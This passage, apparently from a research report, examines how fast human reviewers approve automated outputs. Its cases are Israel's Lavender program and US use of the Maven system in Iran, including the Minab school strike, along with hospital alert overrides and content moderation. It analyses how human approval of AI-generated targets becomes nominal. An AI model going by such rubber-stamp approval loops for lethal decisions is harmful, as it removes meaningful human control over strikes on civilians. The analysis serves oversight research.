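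In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software intended to fix many of the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reported that simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The software alone had not solved the problem, but the test could not show how well it would work with a properly prepared crew, because the crews had not met their training goals beforehand.

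The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, later found that Patriot had become so complex that it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised. He gave no rates, so his account does not show whether they had become less common.

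## Approving AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew has little time to decide because a missile may already be on its way. An officer who approves a list of people or buildings to bomb often has no such deadline, but software can add targets to the list faster than she can examine them. Her time for each target then depends on how many her commanders want and how many people they assign to check them.

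### What officers said about Lavender

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe how the army chose some of its targets.

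According to the officers, Lavender is a machine-learning program trained to recognize the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

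In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check evidence of the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the officers said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, and the old process was too slow for that many people.

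About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's names without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence. A senior officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, and could then get permission to bomb once someone had assessed the expected harm to civilians. *Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes him, in translation, as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

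The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* later attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general, which goes further than the original article. The claim that officers checked only the target's sex has wider support, because Abraham attributes it to his sources collectively.

### The Israeli military's account

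The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a military target.

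A longer explanation from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes several stages of review. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve that identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The rules require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. An entry in Lavender cannot be the only basis for identifying someone as a target. The IDF says the tool reduces errors by helping analysts find relevant information.

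If officers followed these rules, B.'s 20 seconds could not have been the whole review. But the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Commanders could have relaxed a rule in practice, or Abraham's sources could have worked in atypical units. The IDF gives no figures for how long its analysts spend on a name or how many names they reject, so its account does not settle the matter.

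The two accounts conflict more directly over whether such a program makes predictions. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. The lecture is good evidence that the military had a predictive tool, although he was describing its use in 2021 and did not name Lavender. He also said that people make the final decisions, which is consistent with either account of how carefully they make them.

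No outsider has been able to check the central claims. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that a full judgement would require access to the systems. Abraham says in +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT* that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim and often gets four or five. Having several sources makes an invented story less likely, but they could still be wrong about how other units worked.

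The scale of target production is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

### The arithmetic of 37,000 names

One person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. The table also gives the number of analysts needed to finish in six weeks if each works eight hours every day.

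| Time per name | Total time | Analysts needed for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | About 9 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | About 55 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | About 220 |

Nobody has published a measurement of how long a competent check would take, so the longer times are only illustrations. The list also changed constantly and peaked at 37,000. Still, 55 analysts is a modest number for an army at war. Even if a proper check took two hours, the army would have needed a few hundred trained people, which would have been difficult but physically possible.

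B.'s workload alone does not seem to explain his speed. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, checking each for 20 seconds would take 20 minutes in total. With six hours a day for review, he could have spent six minutes on each name. Other duties may have filled his day, but he said that the army did not require a longer check.

Adding reviewers might not have given each name more time. B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked people with lower ratings. If commanders lower the threshold when reviewers have spare time, adding reviewers or speeding up their work makes the list longer, and the time per name stays short.

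Some parts of the process had a real deadline. The officers described another program, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked man entered his home, and he might soon leave again. But an analyst could have checked whether he was a militant days before the alert. Only his location needed checking at the last moment, and according to the officers, the army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left because nobody had verified in real time that he was still inside.

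### What checking a target's sex can detect

The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Checking that a target is male takes little time and should rarely reject someone correctly listed. But it cannot distinguish a militant from a civilian man, and most of the errors the officers described involved men.

Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. According to B., whom Abraham quotes, most of its errors occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The officer would see a male target and approve the strike.

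Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and that 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only each target's sex, and always gets it right, stops those 10 and approves the other 990, of which 90 are wrong. She catches 10% of the wrong names, and the share of wrong names falls only from 10% of the original list to 9.1% of the approved names. If half the wrong names were women, she would catch 50% of them, and about 5% of the approved names would still be wrong.

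Spending 20 minutes on the same question would not improve these results. The officer can catch only the share of wrong names that belong to women, and she reaches that limit on the speed-accuracy curve within seconds. To catch the error with the phone, she would need evidence that the phone had a new user, such as a recent recording of his voice. Half an hour with old phone records might not reveal the new user.

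The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If it applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A sample of 400 names would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The checkers assessed whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government. If they counted any of that government's civilian employees as correctly marked, the share of people who were not fighters was higher than 10%. Lowering the rating threshold would probably have raised it further.

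Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even a careful reviewer who sees only the output of such tools will repeat their mistakes.

### Whether the officers had reason to accept the errors

Some of Abraham's sources defended the practice. One said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, because in war there is no time to build a case against every target. He accepted that this meant sometimes attacking the wrong person.

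This argument omits what the army would lose by waiting, which is little if a junior militant matters little. A mistaken strike on a family home, however, can kill everyone inside. The target's low value is therefore a reason to check more carefully or not to strike at all. The argument would be stronger if many junior militants together posed a serious threat that the army could reduce only by attacking them quickly.

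B. offered a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger could well make a reviewer approve bad targets, so a program may sometimes be more reliable. But the army could have used both, and a reviewer who could only remove names would not have made the list worse by acting in anger.

Better identity checks would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies that it assesses civilian harm by category. If the officers are right, this decision about acceptable harm would have led to civilian deaths even when the target was correctly identified.

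### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They report a pace more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

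In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

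The two claims probably describe different parts of the process, but the statement does not define either. "Seconds" could mean only the time the software takes to match a target with information about it, after which a person might review the result for an hour, or it could include the approval. We cannot tell from the testimony how long anyone spent deciding whether a target was valid.

Reviewing each of the first 1,000 targets for thirty minutes would have taken 500 hours, which would have required about 21 people working at any one time over the 24 hours. Across the whole campaign, the average of 342 strikes a day would have required about 171 hours of daily review. Stanley says Maven has more than 50,000 users. Most of them presumably have other jobs and lack the training to verify targets, but the figures suggest that the military could have staffed a half-hour check if it chose to.

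### The military case for speed

Stanley argues for the software by describing the work it replaced. Analysts spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, then moved between eight disconnected screens to combine the information. Tired analysts will miss things. If software gathers the relevant evidence in a minute instead of an hour, a sound review takes less time, and the analyst can spend more of her time on judgement. The IDF makes the same argument for its own tools.

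Speed also has direct military value. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away while analysts are discussing it, and that delay endangers the people its missiles would hit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the US must "stay ahead" in AI and named targeting cycles as one area where AI gives an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

This is a good reason to search for evidence faster and to act quickly against moving targets. It is a weaker reason to hurry the review of a building that has stood in the same place for years, because the military can check the building before a campaign begins. In a war that it starts, the military can also choose when the campaign begins.

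The effect of faster tools on review also depends on how the military uses the time they save. It can examine each target more carefully or approve more targets. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology works. He measures success by the number of targets struck, the shorter timelines and the growth in users, but gives no rate of wrong targets.

### The strike on the school in Minab

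On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are higher. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 and says 170 to 264 students were present when a Tomahawk cruise missile struck.

Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Report* that by March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had attributed the strike to a "targeting error". The US had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of reports in the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building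 several times without updating its entry, and the military used seven-year-old imagery.

Important details of the strike are still missing because the Pentagon has delayed explaining it. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

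AI's role in the error is unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Even if Maven recommended the site, staff working without AI could have taken the same target from the database, because the wrong classification was years older than the campaign.

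David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is an informed opinion rather than a finding, and even if he is right, it would not show that the approval was meaningful. An officer who saw only the old classification would presumably have approved the strike whether the building was still a naval facility or had become a school, so by the counterfactual test her approval would have been nominal however carefully she studied the file. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

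The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on preventing such harm. The Intercept (2026) reports that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. If those nine had done nothing but check strikes, each would have had about 38 a day during the campaign, or under 13 minutes per strike in an eight-hour shift. A staff of 40 would have had about 56 minutes per strike. It is unknown whether a larger centre would have found the error at Minab, because even an hour would have helped little without access to newer information.

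### A longer review or a fresh check

An old image of a naval facility cannot reveal a school that moved in later, however long the reviewer studies it.

Evidence that was accurate when collected can become outdated. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of military sites change to civilian use each year. After seven years, about 13% would have changed, and a reviewer who correctly read a seven-year-old image of each site would approve them all as military targets. With month-old images, the share of civilian sites approved would be below 0.2%. A limit on the age of the evidence can therefore matter more than a minimum time for reading it.

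A longer look at the same material might have helped at Minab. The imagery dated from about the year in which the analyst noticed changes, so it may already have shown signs of them. A reviewer with more time might also have noticed the date and asked for a new image. But either would have required someone to suspect a problem, and several earlier reviews had failed to correct the entry.

The analyst who flagged the changes had looked at the site and recognised that something was different. The failure came at the last step of the three-part formula for the catch rate, because a note in a separate tool could not stop a strike. Linking that tool to the target database would have shown the warning to every later reviewer and added almost no review time.

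A House bill that Axios reported on in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would not necessarily have caught the error either, because a seven-year-old satellite image is a non-AI source. The rule would need to require recent evidence that did not come from the same database entry.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could be well suited to this, since it could compare every entry with new imagery, search other databases for notes like the one from 2019, and flag any target whose evidence is out of date. But if it only checks an old entry against reports that rely on that entry, it will confirm the mistake, much as the second Patriot battery appeared to confirm the missile the first one reported.

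## Clinical alerts and the effect of repetition

Software that flags doubtful targets helps only if reviewers read the flags. Hospitals have long faced a similar problem with prescribing software, which shows doctors warnings throughout the day and logs how quickly the doctors close each one.

### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record for problems such as an allergy, a harmful interaction with another drug, an unsafe dose or poor kidney function. If the order matches one of its rules, an alert appears before she can sign. She can then cancel or change the order, or *override* the alert and go ahead as planned. Some systems prompt her for a reason, and a common one is "will monitor".

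At an approval gate, a person approves an action that software proposes, whereas a prescribing alert warns a doctor about an action she has proposed herself. Automation bias therefore has opposite effects. A doctor who trusts the software too much gives up a sound prescription, while a developer who trusts her AI agent too much runs a bad command. Alerts also appear only when a rule has found a possible problem, but many approval gates stop routine actions as well. For both reasons, a hospital's override rate is a poor guide to what the approval rate should be elsewhere.

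In both settings, however, one click lets people continue working, so those who stop reading will tend to let the action through. Overriding a correct warning is the closest clinical equivalent of approving a dangerous command.

### How long clinicians look at an alert

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds and 26% in under 2. In outpatient clinics, they closed 39% in under 3 seconds.

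Many of these alerts concerned paperwork or minor tasks, such as offering sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes. Safety alerts made up about 4% of the total, and clinicians kept them open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others. They may have spent some of that extra time typing a reply or changing an order.

The Duke study left out drug-interaction alerts because it could not time them accurately from the logs. McDaniel and colleagues had earlier timed 25,965 such alerts at an American children's hospital and found a median of 8 seconds. The median was 7 seconds for the most frequent alerts and 11 seconds for those that appeared only once, according to Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*.

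Kim Huat Goh and colleagues (2022) recorded the shortest times in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, which followed a single new alert from its first day at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, which can cause infection if it stays in too long. Doctors dismissed 91% of the 66,049 reminders. They dismissed 72.5% of all reminders in under 3 seconds and 13.2% in under 1 second.

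An ordinary reader reads about four words a second, so nobody read the catheter reminder in under a second. But its main text never changed, so a doctor who had seen it before could recognise it without reading it. Unless she had already decided whether this patient still needed the catheter, she did not have time to consider it. A fast response is more worrying when the important part of a message changes from one alert to the next, as the drug names do in an interaction alert.

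### When a quick override is right

A doctor may already know how to respond to a drug warning, either because she has prescribed the same two drugs to the same patient for years or because the warning is wrong. In one group of intensive care units, the software warned about combining two blood thinners when the doctor was replacing one with the other.

Researchers can test whether overrides are sound by having pharmacists or doctors check the patients' charts afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides the checkers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Each research team chose its own criteria, which probably explains part of this spread.

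One study in the review covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode 73% of alerts, and about 40% of the overrides were inappropriate. The results varied widely by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 62% |
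| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 26% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2% |

These results suggest that clinicians heeded at most about 48% of valid warnings. Out of 1,000 alerts, they overrode 733 and accepted 267. About 293 of the overrides were inappropriate, so if every acceptance was correct, clinicians heeded 267 of about 560 valid warnings.

Overrides were more often appropriate elsewhere. In six intensive care units, pharmacists judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Possible or definite harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. In nearly all these cases the drug was only a possible cause, but the gap suggests that the pharmacists' criteria identified real danger. In primary care, Slight, Seger and colleagues found in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) that 68% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction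 alerts were appropriate, although they had chosen the clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

An appropriate override does not show that the clinician read the alert. Clinicians in the intensive care units overrode 88.5% of alerts. If 82% of those overrides were appropriate, a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right at least 72% of the time. Her correct overrides would still be nominal, because she would have overridden a valid warning too.

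Better evidence that clinicians use their own knowledge comes from an alert about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to break them down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports 2,361 of these alerts over five years. Clinicians accepted 40% of them when the patient had already used such a painkiller and 96% when the patient had not. They were evidently responding to something about the patient rather than clicking the same button each time. This difference does not establish whether earlier use made the drug safe for these patients.

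*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review of hospital software, warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care. Dwell time, the time a reviewer spends on a decision, has a similar weakness, because only checking the decisions can show whether quick answers were wrong.

### Habituation and overload

Hospital staff often blame "alert fatigue" when clinicians ignore warnings. The term covers both habituation, which depends on how often a clinician has seen the same alert before, and *overload*, which occurs when she receives more information at once than she has the time or mental capacity to sort. A hospital could address habituation by changing an alert's appearance, but this would do little for a doctor who faces six alerts at the same time.

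Response times fall with repetition. At Duke, the median time clinicians spent on a new alert about high blood pressure fell from 10 seconds at first to 6 seconds by the third month. Doctors in Singapore spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first catheter reminder and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth.

Goh's team also asked whether dismissing an alert makes the next dismissal more likely. They gave each doctor a habit score H, which started at zero and changed after every reminder:

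new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the reminder and 0 if she acted on it, and α sets how fast the habit forms. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65. Acting on one reminder lowers it to 0.59, and two more dismissals raise it back above 0.65.

When the score H was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the doctor would dismiss the next reminder were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. Interns and senior specialists showed the same pattern. The analysis adjusted for stable differences between doctors and for how often each had seen the reminder, but it cannot prove that habit caused the dismissals. Unless a doctor acted on the reminder, it came back every time she opened the patient's record, eight times per patient on average. A doctor who had already decided that the catheter should stay had little reason to reconsider later the same day.

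Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate habituation from overload. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received over a million reminders, such as those for vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts. If habituation were the main problem, clinicians should accept a new reminder less often over time. Only one of six new reminders followed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season, which may explain the decline.

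The evidence for overload was stronger. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no measurable difference, though a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was.

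The 30% figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of the effect could come from clinicians with a fixed amount of time choosing among more requests. A clinician who has time to act on exactly one reminder per visit accepts 31% of them if she receives 3.2, the median in this study, and 24% if she receives 4.2. Her acceptance rate falls by nearly a quarter even though she acts on just as many reminders. That is still overload, but it doesn't mean that clinicians read each reminder less carefully.

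Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. A steady acceptance rate doesn't show steady attention either, since clinicians may learn to give the same answers faster.

Participants in the experiment by Baysari and colleagues became faster without becoming less accurate. The 127 participants were university students with no experience of prescribing software. Each entered 60 drug orders for fictional patients, and alerts interrupted 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the student's group. Every student then entered 20 more orders with the same ten alerts.

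| Orders with alerts in the first round | Median time per alert in the second round | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on each, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Students who took longer over an alert were no more likely to answer it correctly. Students probably no longer needed some of the lost time, because they had learned where to look.

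The same students had much more trouble when the right answer was to cancel the order. Their odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times higher when they had to override the alert. Baysari and colleagues suggest that overriding was more rewarding because it completed the list of orders, and nobody told students when they had made a mistake. A developer at an approval gate has the same incentive, and repeated permission prompts may train her in the same way.

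This experiment is less reassuring about situations where errors are rare. Half the alerts in the second round pointed to a real mistake, so students had good reason to keep checking.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. People missed the target 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% of the time when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and dangerous items in luggage.

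*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well specialists found the same breast cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% in a test set where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. With the same miss rates, an organisation that tested its reviewers on a set full of errors would measure a catch rate of 88%, when their rate in ordinary work was 70%.

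Dangerous proposals at an approval gate may be much rarer than 1 in 100. The closest evidence comes from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than real screeners, and some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

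When bad proposals are rare, a reviewer can miss most of them and still be following a sensible policy. Suppose she has a d′ of 2.5 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false stops equally. If half the proposals are bad, she does best by catching 89% of them and wrongly stopping 11% of the sound ones. If only 1% are bad, she does best by demanding much stronger evidence before she stops any, so she catches just 28% of the bad proposals and wrongly stops 0.1% of the sound ones. Over 10,000 proposals, she then makes about 80 mistakes, compared with about 1,060 under the first policy.

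The reviewer tells good proposals from bad equally well in both cases, but 72 of her 80 mistakes are approvals of bad proposals, usually the more harmful kind of mistake. An employer who rewards overall accuracy encourages this result.

More time does not reliably solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. One would expect that trade-off if people had become more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. The result is also part of the case for planting test items in a reviewer's queue.

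Haste does explain some misses. In another laboratory experiment, people who could correct their previous answer caught many of their own errors, which suggests that they had noticed the target but pressed the wrong key too quickly. A way to undo an approval would help with such slips, but not when the reviewer never noticed the problem.

Inattention may be a larger cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. If they are right, this would explain why slowing people down did so little, since their minds can also wander during a longer wait.

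In all these experiments, people looked for objects in pictures. Reading a prescription or a command involves more reasoning, so the same percentages may not apply. But a reviewer who has approved hundreds of sound proposals in a row has the same reason to expect the next one to be sound.

### Cutting the number of alerts

If most alerts are irrelevant, removing the irrelevant ones should reduce overload and make valid alerts a larger share of those that remain. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) notes that the best number of alerts is unknown and that clinicians in some studies ignored as many as 96% of them.

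*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports a survey in which 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted dismissing some unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This is good evidence that doctors had gained little from those alerts, but it does not show that they paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

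A falling override rate doesn't show that clinicians are paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose pharmacists there had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. If they still accepted the same 70, the override rate would fall from 93% to 86% without anyone reading more carefully. To know whether attention has improved, a hospital has to count how many valid warnings clinicians heed before and after the change.

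Override logs help identify alerts that don't work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a method that staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, developed to trace alerts that clinicians routinely overrode and repair the faulty ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for allergy warnings that contradict evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. It argues that these should be removed because false warnings make overriding a habit, and clinicians then miss the true ones.

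A specific alert can remain effective for years. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of painkiller alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, even though the number of alerts per year more than doubled. These alerts were still rare, at most about 600 a year.

An alert can also work within seconds if it supplies what the clinician needs. Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, studied a warning that appeared when a doctor in the Detroit area ordered the wrong antibiotic, or too long a course, for a sinus infection. The warning named the recommended treatment and offered a ready-made prescription. Doctors took a median of 7 seconds to respond, and the share of patients who received the recommended treatment rose from 7% to 30%.

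The study compared the same months in two successive years, so other changes may have contributed, and most patients still did not get the recommended course. But the doctors did not have to look anything up or rewrite the order. In terms of the speed-accuracy curve, the alert reduced the time doctors needed instead of increasing the time they spent.

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and simple reminders stopped 1%. Part of the gap probably reflects how serious and clear-cut the errors were at each level. A strict alert also stops doctors who have a good reason to go ahead, as a trial of a near-absolute block on one prescription showed.

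## Content moderation and bulk insurance denials

A doctor who closes a drug alert mostly decides for herself how long to look at it. Content moderators and insurance doctors often work for employers who count their decisions, so their review time depends partly on what those employers measure and reward.

### How a flagged post reaches a moderator

A post on a large social network usually reaches a human moderator because a user reported it or a classifier scored it as likely to break the rules. Platforms commonly let software remove the clearest violations and send less certain cases to a queue that puts the most harmful or fastest-spreading posts first. The moderator checks the post against the platform's rules and removes it, leaves it up or passes it to a specialist. A flagged post often stays visible while it waits, so a slow review can let harm continue.

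In 2010, about a dozen people at Facebook moderated content using a one-page checklist, according to Just Security. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (2020), Paul Barrett's report for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, counted 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by outside contractors, and about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products. It called these numbers "grossly inadequate" for the volume of posts.

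CXOToday's *Facebook's Content Moderation Strategy is 'Grossly Inadequate', Finds Study* reports Barrett's estimate that users and software flagged more than 3 million items a day on Facebook. If 15,000 people split 3 million items equally over an eight-hour day, each would have 200 items and 144 seconds for each one.

That figure is probably too high. YouTube said in 2020 that its moderators could review content for no more than five hours a day, according to Digital Trends. If Facebook had the same limit, the average would fall to 90 seconds. If each moderator also worked five days a week while posts arrived on all seven, it would fall to 64 seconds.

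Dividing staff hours by the number of items estimates the time available for each review, but measuring the time spent requires a log of when each item was opened and closed. Moderators have twice as long per item as the estimate if software settles half the flags without a person, and half as long if two people must check each item. An average also doesn't show how review times vary. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each of nine posts and ten minutes on the tenth, a long video, averages 87 seconds per post, almost three times what she spends on most of them.

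Facebook reported that its moderators made the wrong decision about 10% of the time, from which Barrett calculated about 300,000 mistakes a day. The calculation assumes that a person reviewed every flagged item. The 10% combines posts wrongly removed with posts wrongly left up. If a tenth of flagged posts broke the rules, a moderator who left everything up without looking would also be wrong 10% of the time.

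### What the EU's transparency reports measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish some of the figures that Barrett had to estimate. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year. Since early 2026 they have used a common template, which covers data from July 2025 onwards. They must state how many moderators they have for each official EU language, how many complaints they received about their decisions, and how many decisions they reversed after a complaint. They must also give an error rate for automated moderation.

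None of these figures measures how long a moderator looks at a post. Platforms report the median time they take to act on a user's notice, but that time includes the wait in the queue. If a post waits six hours and a moderator then examines it for 20 seconds, the platform records about six hours for that post.

Platforms must publish an error rate for their automated tools but not for their human moderators. The reversal figures include human decisions, but only those that somebody challenged. Dividing decisions by staff gives a poor estimate of review time, because software makes many of the decisions and a moderator who handles two languages may appear under both.

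### How targets set the time

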